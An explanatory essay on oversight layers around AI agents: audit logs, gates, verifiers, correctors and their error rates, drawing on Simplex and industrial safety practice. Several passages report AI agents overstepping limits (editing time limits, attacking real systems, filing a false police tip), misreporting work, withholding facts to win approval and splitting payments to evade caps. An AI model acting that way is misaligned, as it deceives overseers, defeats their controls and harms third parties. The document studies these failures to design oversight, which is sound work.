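# Oversight layers around AI agents and improvements to the agents themselves: the difference, and the evidence each claim needs

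## Agents, harnesses and the layers placed around them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a refund. Developers can make the agent better at its tasks, for instance with a stronger model or better tools, or they can surround it with layers that record, block, check or repair what it does. A capability claim is that an agent completes more or harder tasks at a stated cost. An oversight claim is that people or software now record, catch, prevent or undo more of the agent's errors. Both kinds of change can raise the same benchmark score, so they are easy to confuse.

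### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a model to take actions. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with particular arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs the operation, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message for the user.

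The model proposes actions but never touches the files or the database itself. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) states, "A proposal is not an executed action." Other software can intervene between the proposal and the execution, and many oversight mechanisms operate at that point.

Engineers call the software that runs the loop a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. It includes the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the rules for retrying and stopping. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define an agent as a pair (m, h), where m is the model and h is the harness, and they break the harness into three procedures, C, U and T. From the starting state of a task, the harness repeats these steps for as long as T(state) = 0:

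```
context                  =  C(state)
action                   ~  m(context)
observation, new state   ~  U(state, action)
```

C builds the text that reaches the model. The model then produces an action, and the "~" marks a random draw, since the same context can yield different actions on different runs. U executes the action, collects the result and updates the state, which holds the history, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. T determines when to stop. C matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the history of a long task exceeds that limit, the harness has to cut or summarize it, which in a medical task can determine what clinical evidence the model still has.

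No test therefore measures a model's skill as an agent by itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that an evaluation of an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. In medical tests by Wang and colleagues, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes.

The base agent is the model and harness before anyone adds an oversight layer. An oversight layer is a component outside the base agent that records, blocks, judges or repairs the agent's actions or results. People disagree about where the agent ends. Guo and colleagues, for example, count permission gates, rollback and audit traces as parts of the harness.

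### Four kinds of layer

Audit means recording what an agent did and reviewing it afterwards. Control means permitting or blocking a proposed action before it takes effect. Verification means judging whether an action or result is right by some standard. Correction means changing the outcome after a fault is found, whether by retrying, revising, choosing among several attempts or rolling back. To classify a product, it helps to ask when it acts and what it may change.

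*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, distinguishes three points at which an agent's behavior can be checked. A check before execution can reject the whole plan before the agent acts, but it needs a complete plan, and many agents plan as they go. Checking each action as it comes works for these agents, but it cannot cover actions they have not yet generated. A check on the finished record can cover everything the agent did, but it comes too late to prevent harm.

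*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that a critic may examine a step the agent has only proposed, while a scheduled review may have a user look over steps the agent has already taken. Both are inspections, and timing alone is not enough to distinguish the layers, which often differ in what they can do about a problem they find. Dantas and colleagues separate systems that report a violation from systems that intervene, and note that the original papers commonly call both "runtime monitoring".

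According to Anthropic's documentation, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can attach hooks, small programs that run before and after every tool call. A hook that signals an error before the call blocks it. If the hook signals the same error after the call, the model only receives the error message, because the tool has already run.

### One cancellation, four layers

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by giving each one a database, a set of tools and a written policy, while a second language model plays the customer. In the airline version, a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. So if a customer bought an uninsured economy ticket three days ago and wants to cancel because of a change of plans, the agent must refuse.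 *GRADUS* (2026), which rewrites the policy as explicit conditions on each tool, uses this combination as its example of a blocked cancellation.

The tool that cancels bookings does not check these rules. The policy document states this and makes the agent responsible for applying them. If the model misses a rule and calls the tool anyway, the tool marks the booking as cancelled and enters a refund, and the agent reports success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls this a silent failure. An operator watching the run would see a satisfied customer and no error messages in the transcript.

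An audit log records the customer's request, the tool call, its arguments and its result. A reviewer who checks the log against the fare rules the next morning finds a refund that the airline did not owe, but the booking stays cancelled until someone acts on that finding. A good log also records tool calls that were not executed. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a system that sits between the model's tool calls and their execution and records allowed, blocked and pending calls as distinct events.

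A gate checks a single action mid-task, after which the agent can carry on. Reddy and colleagues define theirs as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It makes no call to a language model and writes nothing. In the airline case, it would look up the cabin, the booking time, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown any part of the trip, find no ground for cancelling, and reject. The cancellation tool would not run, and the model would instead receive the reason for the refusal, which it could pass on to the customer. Adding such a gate can require little new code. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports adding one to τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, by overriding one method in the benchmark's code, so that a refusal reaches the model as an ordinary tool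 error. Someone still has to turn the policy into code, and the policy lists grounds for allowing cancellation, not for blocking it. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into gates, therefore has to derive a rule that blocks the call when none of the listed grounds holds.

A verifier produces a verdict, in this case that the cancellation breaks the policy. It might be a fixed rule, a test, a second model or a person. The verdict has no effect by itself, so the result depends on where the designers put the verifier. If it runs before the call and can refuse it, it is the part of a gate that decides whether the call goes ahead. If it runs after the agent has finished, it can serve as a final filter, a layer that can only release or withhold a finished result. A final filter would be adequate if the agent's product were a written report, but it is almost useless to the airline,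 since it could withhold the message announcing the cancellation while the booking remained cancelled. Anthropic's guide to evaluation separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for much the same reason. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A corrector would reinstate the booking and reverse the refund. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares for this by pairing the actions in a workflow with compensating ones. Compensation can still fail for reasons outside the software, for example if the airline has already sold the seat to someone else. Correction can also mean trying again after a gate refuses an action, which in this case might get the customer the cancellation. *GRADUS* notes that an upgrade to business class makes the blocked booking cancellable. A gate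 that checks each call against the written rules would allow the upgrade and then the cancellation, whether or not the airline had that route in mind when it wrote the rules.

### Counting a layer's errors

Layers make mistakes too. Imagine a gate that checks 1,000 proposed cancellations, of which the policy forbids 100.

| | Gate flags it | Gate lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden cancellation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
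| Permitted cancellation | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of bad actions that the gate lets through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of good actions that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are bad, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

Coverage is the share of tasks, rather than single actions, on which the system delivers a result instead of abstaining. If each row of the airline's queue is one customer with one request, and the airline hands every flagged case to its staff, the agent's coverage is 875 of 1,000, or 87.5%. Coverage will be higher if the agent can continue after a refusal and resolve the request another way.

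Precision depends on how common the errors are, so a figure measured in one setting can mislead in another. Suppose the policy forbade only 20 of the 1,000 cancellations, and the gate kept the same miss rate and false alarm rate. It would flag 16 cancellations correctly and 49 permitted ones wrongly, and its precision would drop from 64% to about 25%. A better base agent would lower the gate's precision in the same way, because it would propose fewer forbidden actions.

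Real gates vary widely in precision. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls their gates had blocked with the reference solution for each task. The gate on cancellations was right in all 161 of its blocks, while a gate on baggage changes was right in 2 of 42, a precision of 5%. The comparison covers only blocked calls, so it doesn't measure the miss rate, and a gate with perfect precision could still let most violations through.

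Any such count also needs a standard for what is "bad", and reasonable standards can conflict. In one task in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy booking and then changes its flights. The agent tried to change the flights first, and the gate blocked the call because the policy forbids flight changes in basic economy. The block was a false alarm according to the reference solution's list of calls, but it was correct under the policy because the booking had not yet been upgraded.

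### Average success and pass^k

An airline's agent meets the same kind of request over and over, and its customers care whether it gets the request right every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

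(c choose k) / (n choose k),

the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, that is 6 out of 10, or 60%. At k = 1, pass^k is simply the average success rate.

Pass@k, an older measure with a similar name, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In an example of pass^k from Anthropic's guide, an agent succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row (pass^3) is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (pass@3) is about 98%. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with work such as programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt. When an agent cancels a customer's flight, the airline can't run several attempts and keep the best one.

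An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and an agent that has an even chance on every task both average 50%. The first agent's pass^k stays at 50% however large k becomes, and its operator can learn which requests to send to staff. The second agent's pass^5 is about 3%. Actual agents tend to fall somewhere between. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, averaged 29.6% on the 50 airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues used. Its pass^5 was 8.0%, so it solved four tasks in all five runs. If it had been equally likely to solve each of the 50 tasks, its pass^5 would have been about 0.2%.

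The problem persists in newer models. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low across all the models, with a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k, even though the researchers turned off adjustable randomness in the models' output wherever they could.

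If a test marks runs incorrectly, both average success and pass^k will be inaccurate. τ-bench counts a run as a success if the final database matches the expected one and the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can do both and still break the policy, for example by acting without the customer's explicit confirmation. Correct runs can also be marked as failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key. On a task with a wrong answer in the key, an agent that treats the customer correctly every time can score a pass^k of zero.

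## What separates an overseen agent from a more capable one

Since a benchmark score alone cannot separate a capability claim from an oversight claim, both need a more exact statement.

### The two claims, stated exactly

To support a capability claim, researchers compare an old agent with a new one on the same tasks and at a stated cost. An oversight claim is about a layer added to an agent, so they run the same agent with and without the layer and compare the share of its errors that people or software record, catch, prevent or undo. They also need to measure the false alarm rate, because a layer that flags everything will catch every error.

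A claim that an agent is more capable needs evidence of a higher P(right), the probability that it completes a task from the set. A claim that oversight catches errors needs evidence of a low miss rate, 1 − P(flagged | wrong), and a low false alarm rate, P(flagged | right). The miss rate does not depend on how many errors the agent makes, though it may depend on what kinds. An agent's capability therefore doesn't determine how good its oversight is.

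### One layer on 1,000 tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and gets 700 right. An oversight layer checks each finished result and flags 240 of the 300 wrong ones and 70 of the 700 right ones, so its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 10%. The operator can withhold the 310 flagged results, or send them back to the agent and deliver whatever it returns.

| Arrangement | Right results delivered | Wrong results delivered | Results withheld |
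|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Layer as a final filter | 630 | 60 | 310 |
| Flagged work sent back once | 806 | 194 | 0 |
| Better model, no layer | 806 | 194 | 0 |

With the final filter, 91% of the delivered results are right, up from 70%, but the number of correctly completed tasks falls from 700 to 630. No final filter can raise that number, because for each task it delivers either the agent's own result or nothing. If the agent gets R tasks right and the filter's false alarm rate is f, the filter delivers R(1 − f) right results, which is at most R.

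The filter may still be worth having. Suppose a wrong result does c times as much harm as a right result does good, and a withheld result does neither. The agent alone is worth 700 − 300c and the filtered agent 630 − 60c, so the filtered agent is better when c is above about 0.29. An airline that loses more on a wrong refund than it gains from a correct one would want the filter.

The third row assumes that the agent's second attempt is right on 120 of the 240 flagged wrong results and on 56 of the 70 flagged right ones, spoiling the other 14. Adding these to the 630 unflagged right results gives 806. The 194 wrong results are the 60 that the layer missed, the 120 that the agent failed to repair and the 14 that it spoiled. The layer raised the same flags as before, so the extra completed tasks came from the agent's second attempts. How often real agents succeed at such attempts is a separate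 question.

A gate can also increase the number of completed tasks, and some have done so on benchmarks. This is possible because the agent continues after a refusal and may do something it would not otherwise have done. In the airline case, the agent completes the task correctly by explaining the refusal to the customer. If a refusal ended the run, the gate would help complete tasks no more than a final filter would.

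The better model in the last row has the same score as the corrected agent without needing 1,000 checks or 310 second attempts. But the operator of the corrected agent has a list of 310 suspect tasks, which includes 134 of the 194 remaining errors. Staff who review that list will find 69% of the errors, compared with about 60 errors, or 31%, if they review 310 of the better model's results at random.

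The operator with the layer can also change what happens to flagged results without changing the agent. For example, it could withhold flagged refunds but send flagged seat changes back for another try. Across all 1,000 tasks, withholding flagged results would be better than sending them back if a wrong result did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one did good. An operator with only the better model doesn't have this choice, but it could add the layer. With the layer as a final filter, and with the same error rates, the better model would deliver about 725 right results and 39 wrong ones. The layer might miss a larger share of errors, though, because the ones a better model still makes could be harder to spot.

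### Simplex and the protection systems of industrial plant

Long before language models existed, control engineers had to use powerful components they could not verify. Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture as a general way to do this. Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, Bubble Sort, is correct, but cannot verify a faster, more complex one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a small verified component, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. When the fast program finishes, the component checks that the list is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead.

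The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could take the program's place. The method works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. Often no one can check whether an aircraft controller's command is correct, so Simplex uses a weaker test and rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside its stability margin. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should stay within the limits that a simpler one, derived from the Boeing 747, can handle.

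Simplex leaves the complex component as unreliable as it was. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the layer limits a learned controller's authority but does not make the controller verifiable. One engineering project can still improve both the oversight and the component. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008) describes a laboratory where computer-controlled cars kept colliding. Her Simplex prototype improved the vision system's capability until it reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also made the vision system report its confidence, so that other components could stop a car whose location was uncertain.

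Chemical plants similarly separate process control, which keeps production running, from protection systems, which act when something becomes dangerous. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes process control as serving mainly economic purposes and requires protection systems to be sufficiently independent of it. A protective interlock prevents an operator or the control system from doing something that might start a hazard, much as a gate does with an agent. A trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and returns it to a safe state.

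The analogy has limits. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) warns that Simplex does not carry over easily to language models, whose failures come from faulty probabilistic reasoning and disregard of protocols, not from broken hardware or explicit logic errors. Many agent tasks also lack a simple, proven fallback program like Bubble Sort. An airline can hand a disputed cancellation to its staff, but no such program can write a market analysis, even slowly, when the agent gets it wrong. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model proposes industrial actions and an independent evaluator rules on them, borrows the separation from Simplex but disclaims its formal guarantees.

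### Four criteria for an oversight layer

These precedents suggest four criteria for telling an oversight layer from a part of the agent. One is that the operator can remove the layer or move it to another agent. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes an example from Microsoft, which offers Agent Framework for building agents and Agent Governance Toolkit for checking their actions against policy. The toolkit works with models from any provider, and it plugs into a slot for add-on software, so a developer can remove it by deleting a few lines of code. However, being removable isn't enough to make something an oversight layer, because a search tool or a memory store can also plug in and out, and those exist to make the agent better at its tasks.

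Moving a layer to another agent does not always preserve its performance either. The 20% miss rate in the example describes one agent's errors, and another agent may make errors that the layer catches less often. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when a gate's guarantee survives a change of "generator", meaning whatever proposes the actions. Before each decision, the gate must determine a set of permitted actions, and its error rate must be the chance that this set contains any unsafe action at all. The generator must have no route around the gate, and a certified fallback must take over when the gate refuses. Under these conditions,

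P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η.

Γ is the chance that the gate's information about the current state is wrong at some point in the run. εₜ is the chance that the gate's computation at step t permits something unsafe given that information, and η is the remaining chance that the safety case made at design time fails. For an airline gate, stale booking records would count toward Γ. If the gate applies fixed rules correctly, with no randomness, every εₜ is zero. The formula has no term for the generator, so a developer can replace it, even mid-run, without weakening the bound, though a worse generator will have more proposals refused and finish fewer tasks.

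A second criterion is that an oversight layer has authority the agent lacks. The software company Oracle builds its prototype around the rule that "an agent never approves its own action". In its example, a user who has permission to delete files asks an agent for the month's sales report. If the agent tries to delete the report, the prototype blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. An audit log that blocks nothing can also meet this criterion if the agent cannot alter or suppress its entries. But ordinary parts of a harness have authority over the model too. They control what text it receives and when a run ends, mostly to help it finish the task.

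Another possible test is whether the layer checks something other than task success. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under a policy, requires the runtime to determine whether an action is authorized as well as whether it is useful. This test suits the airline, where a forbidden refund can please the customer, but not the layer in the 1,000-task example, which judges only whether results are right. When a benchmark counts a policy violation as a failed task, authorization and task success become the same standard. The test distinguishes checks on permission from checks on correctness, and an overseer may need both.

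The last candidate criterion is that a layer only restricts what can happen and never extends it. Final filters meet this criterion, but Simplex does not, because Bubble Sort delivers a sorted list when the fast program fails to. HSE's guidance also covers protection systems that act on the plant, for example by injecting a chemical to slow a reaction. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) proposes a mediator that can allow, block or rewrite an agent's action, and a rewritten action is one the agent never proposed. Even a gate that only blocks actions can increase the number of completed tasks while reducing the number of permitted actions.

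Authority and removability are the main criteria for identifying an oversight layer. A component is an oversight layer if the agent can't override its verdicts or records, and if the operator could remove it and still have a working agent. A search tool doesn't qualify because it has no authority over the agent, and neither does the code that assembles the model's context, because no agent runs without it. The other two criteria help describe what a layer does. Meeting these criteria doesn't settle which claim a layer supports, since a corrector can be an oversight layer and still raise the number of completed tasks.

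### Hard cases

A coding agent that writes tests and runs them before submitting its work is using a skill. It chooses the tests, decides whether to run them and can submit the code even if they fail. If the company instead runs a fixed set of tests that the agent cannot edit or skip, and accepts only code that passes, those tests are an oversight layer, even if the test files are identical to the agent's. Wan and colleagues reason that information from the generator does no harm if it can only shrink the set of permitted actions. By the same reasoning, a company can safely add the agent's own tests to the required ones. Letting the agent waive a required test because it is confident would allow it to bypass the oversight layer.

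In best-of-n selection, the agent makes n attempts and a selector picks one. The selector is removable, and the agent cannot override its choice. But a selector that must always pick something cannot withhold a bad result, so it delivers a wrong one whenever all n attempts are wrong. Its main effect is to complete more tasks using roughly n times the compute, which supports a capability claim about the agent and selector together. A selector that may reject every attempt can also support an oversight claim, but more attempts give it more chances to make a mistake. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a check wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals, and its mistakes are independent, a generator that submits ten bad proposals gets at least one through 40% of the time. With fifty, the figure is 92%. In general, the probability is 1 − (1 − α)^k for k bad proposals and an error rate of α. By this formula,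 the layer in the 1,000-task example, which has a 20% miss rate, would admit at least one of five wrong results about two-thirds of the time.

Self-critique prompts, which tell a model to check its own work, are often called governance. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) found that putting a long governance procedure at the start of an agent's prompt helped only models with reasoning capacity to spare. One model with 35 billion parameters scored 0.11 lower on prior-authorization tasks with the procedure, while a single sentence telling the agent to verify its writes raised first-attempt successes from 2 to 4 out of 20. For stronger models, replacing the general procedure with a definition of what counted as finished for each task raised success from 40% to 68%. The model can ignore such instructions, and the study's scores measure capability, since they count the tasks the agent completed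 rather than the errors anyone caught.

A reviewer built on the same model as the agent is still an oversight layer if it is a separate component with the power to refuse, and so meets both criteria. But being separate is no evidence that it misses few errors, since two copies of one model may share the same blind spots. HSE warns that identical control processors which monitor each other are extremely vulnerable to common mode failure, where one cause disables both. According to *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to a hierarchy of learned agents, software faults common to every identical copy are the dominant common mode concern in nuclear plants, and the established defense is to use different designs.

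Finally, suppose developers train the agent on a verifier's judgments until the agent avoids the errors the verifier used to flag. The verifier's standard is now in the model's weights, where no one can remove it and it has no authority over what the model does. The oversight layer has become an improvement in capability. If the developers then retire the verifier, they may end up with the better model from the table, which scores 806 and flags nothing. Keeping the verifier may help less than they expect. In the extreme case, training would eliminate exactly the 240 errors that the layer once flagged. The agent would get 940 tasks right, and the layer would catch none of the 60 remaining errors. Its miss rate would rise from 20% to 100%, although the layer itself would be unchanged.

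### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

Cases like these give some force to the objection that only the whole system matters, and that dividing it into an agent and its overseer is a matter of taste. An airline customer receives one answer, and whether the model or a gate prevented a mistake makes no difference to them. Guo and colleagues count gates and audit traces as parts of the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, treats the degree of autonomy as another harness setting, which operators can adjust for each task or tool. Microsoft's toolkit runs in the same process as the agent, through the same slot that developers use for ordinary logging.

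The objection is right for a buyer who only wants to know how many tasks get done, and two systems that score 806 at the same cost are equally good for that buyer. But the boundary also determines what the operator can replace without repeating all of its safety work. In a chemical plant, engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from a British industry group, lists the freedom to make those changes as one reason to keep the two systems separate. The result by Wan and colleagues gives developers the same freedom to replace a model behind a suitable gate. If the refund rules exist only in the model's learned behavior, developers have to test every rule again when they replace the model.

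Separation also makes inspection easier. The 61508 Association expects it to simplify validation of the safety system and reduce the analysis needed to show both systems are sound. An auditor can read a short gate that checks fare rules, but cannot read the same rules from a model's weights. The systems must actually be independent, however. The US nuclear regulator's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (NRC, 2025) calls for independence in data communication as well as in physical and electrical connections, so that a fault in one system cannot spread to another through the messages between them.

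Another difference is who answers for a failure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organization answerable for it. If the airline keeps its cancellation rules in a separate gate with a named owner, an investigator can find out whether someone left out a rule, the gate misapplied it, or the agent bypassed the gate. Companies sometimes separate the people as well. *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, from the market research firm Forrester, cites JPMorgan, where a risk function validates AI models independently of the teams that build them.

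The boundary between an agent and its oversight layer is adjustable, but it isn't arbitrary, because moving it has practical consequences. The 61508 Association describes plant designs that range from fully separate safety and control systems to ones that run both functions on the same controller. Sharing a controller can have advantages, but the plant's owners then need more technical and organizational measures to demonstrate independence. Agent vendors face a similar choice. Siddique reports that checks in the agent's own process take less than a tenth of a millisecond, while Forrester wants oversight outside the agent's execution loop so that it remains available when the agent or its runtime misbehaves.

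Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* argues that most enterprises control credentials, log tool calls and send risky actions to a human approver, but do not govern the agent's reasoning. If a policy caps each payment at $1,000, for example, an agent handling a $5,000 request can make five payments of $1,000, and each will pass the check. An agent could also ask a manager to approve a supplier and mention its low price and fast delivery, but not its pending lawsuit or failed quality audit. If the manager approves, the log will show a normal approval even though the manager lacked relevant information.

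Forrester describes a fix for the payment case that an external layer could apply without access to the agent's plan, which is to tie payments to an invoice and allow only one for each. The original rule failed because it looked at each payment in isolation. The supplier case is harder because a layer can't detect the omission unless it gets the facts about the supplier from somewhere other than the agent. Some vendors go further and have their platform, instead of the agent, write the plan, check it against policy and hand over only approved steps. In Forrester's view, this gains control by removing the ability that justified buying the agent, and it fails on any task whose steps nobody scripted in advance.

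## Audit: recording what an agent did and reviewing it

The audit layer's records limit what a reviewer can find. In Forrester's supplier example, the log included the manager's approval but not the lawsuit the agent had failed to mention, so the approval looked normal.

### What goes into the record

An audit layer can store up to five things about each action, shown here for the agent that cancels an uninsured economy ticket against the airline's policy.

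| Entry | In the airline case | What a reviewer can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | The model asks to cancel the booking | Attempts that a gate blocked |
| Executed call | The cancellation tool runs with certain arguments | Differences between what the model asked for and what ran |
| Result | The tool returns a success message | Errors that the agent ignored or misreported |
| State change | The booking becomes "cancelled" and a refund enters the ledger | Side effects missing from the tool's reply |
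| Approval | A supervisor accepts the refund after seeing the fare and the reason | Approvals based on missing or false information |

An agent's summary of its work is much quicker to read than the tool log, but it can repeat the agent's mistakes because the same model wrote it. A model that misread the fare rules will probably describe the cancellation as allowed, and models sometimes report tool calls that never ran. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call an agent's explanation of itself a "poor, if not harmful, substitute" for a reliable record. They extend this criticism to chain-of-thought, the reasoning text a model writes as it works, which they describe as often inaccurate or incomplete. Outside assessors still ask to see it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR,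 a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. Reviewers still need the tool log to establish what an agent did, though its reasoning text can suggest why.

Reviewers need the record even when they check the final result, because an agent can reach an acceptable answer by a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed first, then averages across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the allowed tolerance and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's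 steps.

### Completeness, fidelity, resistance to alteration and replay

A log is complete if it contains every action the agent took. No one can check this from the log alone, because a missing entry leaves no trace there. The airline could search the database's own change history for every cancellation made with the agent's credentials, then look for a log entry matching each one.

Gaps in coverage also limit what a clean review can show. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which a test runs. That finding applies only to tests inside Anthropic's own sandbox software. The cases in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems all came from tests built by one outside partner,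 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Those cases also illustrate fidelity, which means that the record matches what the software executed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. A reviewer who read only the transcript would have seen the same false description and could have mistaken a real attack for an exercise. Network logs would have shown where the requests went.

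The record also has to be hard to alter. Agents with broad permissions sometimes change files that their users meant as limits. Passi and Singh recount that The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, tried to edit the code to extend the time limit when its experiments exceeded it. An agent with similar access to its log could overwrite entries while tidying up a folder, so the log belongs somewhere the agent cannot write. METR wants companies to treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

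Finally, a reviewer may want to replay a decision to find out why the agent made it. This requires the exact text the model received, the model version, the policy in force at the time and the results of earlier tool calls. A single replay may not reproduce the original action, but 20 replays would indicate whether the wrongful cancellation was a fluke or something the model usually does.

Replay also lets investigators change one detail and see whether the behavior changes. For example, Anthropic edited a transcript from the incidents at its testing partner to give the model better reason to think the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. The false instructions therefore don't fully explain what the model did.

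Storing all this makes the record harder to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log was 7,230 words long.

### Signed receipts

One way to make a record hard to falsify is to have the software that runs the tools issue a signed receipt for every call. That software holds a secret key that the model never sees. For call number i, it computes:

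```
body(i)     =  run, i, tool, arguments, result, time, hash of receipt(i − 1)
receipt(i)  =  body(i), signature(key, body(i))
```

A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. If someone edits a receipt to change a $400 refund to $40, the signature no longer matches. If someone deletes receipt 7, the numbering has a gap, and receipt 8 still contains the missing receipt's hash. Removing the last few receipts would leave no gap, so the operator also needs to copy the latest one regularly to a separate system.

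A program can check the agent's statements against the receipts. If the agent reports that it looked up the customer's insurance but no receipt for a lookup exists, the statement has no support.

The type of signature determines who can check the receipts. The type that takes the least computation uses the same key to sign and check, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That may be acceptable inside one company. An outside auditor needs a public-key signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can produce.

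A valid receipt proves that the tool software recorded a particular call and result, but not that the result was true or that the policy allowed the call. The wrongful cancellation, for example, would have a valid receipt. Receipts also miss actions that bypass the tool software. If an agent writes a script that contacts a website, the receipt may cover only the command that started the script.

### What an audit can claim

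An audit can support claims about what share of faults reviewers find, how long they take to find them, and which component or person caused each one. An investigator can use the five entries in the table to tell whether the model proposed the bad refund, a gate wrongly allowed it, or a supervisor approved it.

An audit cannot support a claim of prevention, because the action is over before anyone reviews it. It also doesn't improve the agent's work, because the agent completes the same tasks with or without the log. Audit findings can lead to changes that prevent harm, but the prevention should then be credited to those changes. For example, Anthropic has deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, and any escape it stops is evidence for the classifier.

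Finding a fault takes three steps, and the chance of success is the product of their probabilities:

P(found) = P(recorded) × P(reviewed | recorded) × P(recognized | reviewed)

Spot checks can reveal faults that an agent repeats but will usually miss an isolated one. For example, if a log captures 99% of faulty actions, staff review a random 5% of runs, and they recognize 80% of the logged faults in those runs, they will find about 4% of all faults. If the same fault occurs in 20 separate runs, they have about a 55% chance of catching it at least once.

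Software can review every run, but then false alarms become a problem. The Next Web reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts. At that scale, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless transcripts would produce about 4,800 false alarms, and people would have to sort through them to find a handful of real incidents.

An expert can miss an error even when looking at the right run. A researcher at the fruit-fly laboratory described an error that can arise when an agent passes data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label then shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without an error message and the resulting graph looks plausible.

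### Two months to find a false police tip

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

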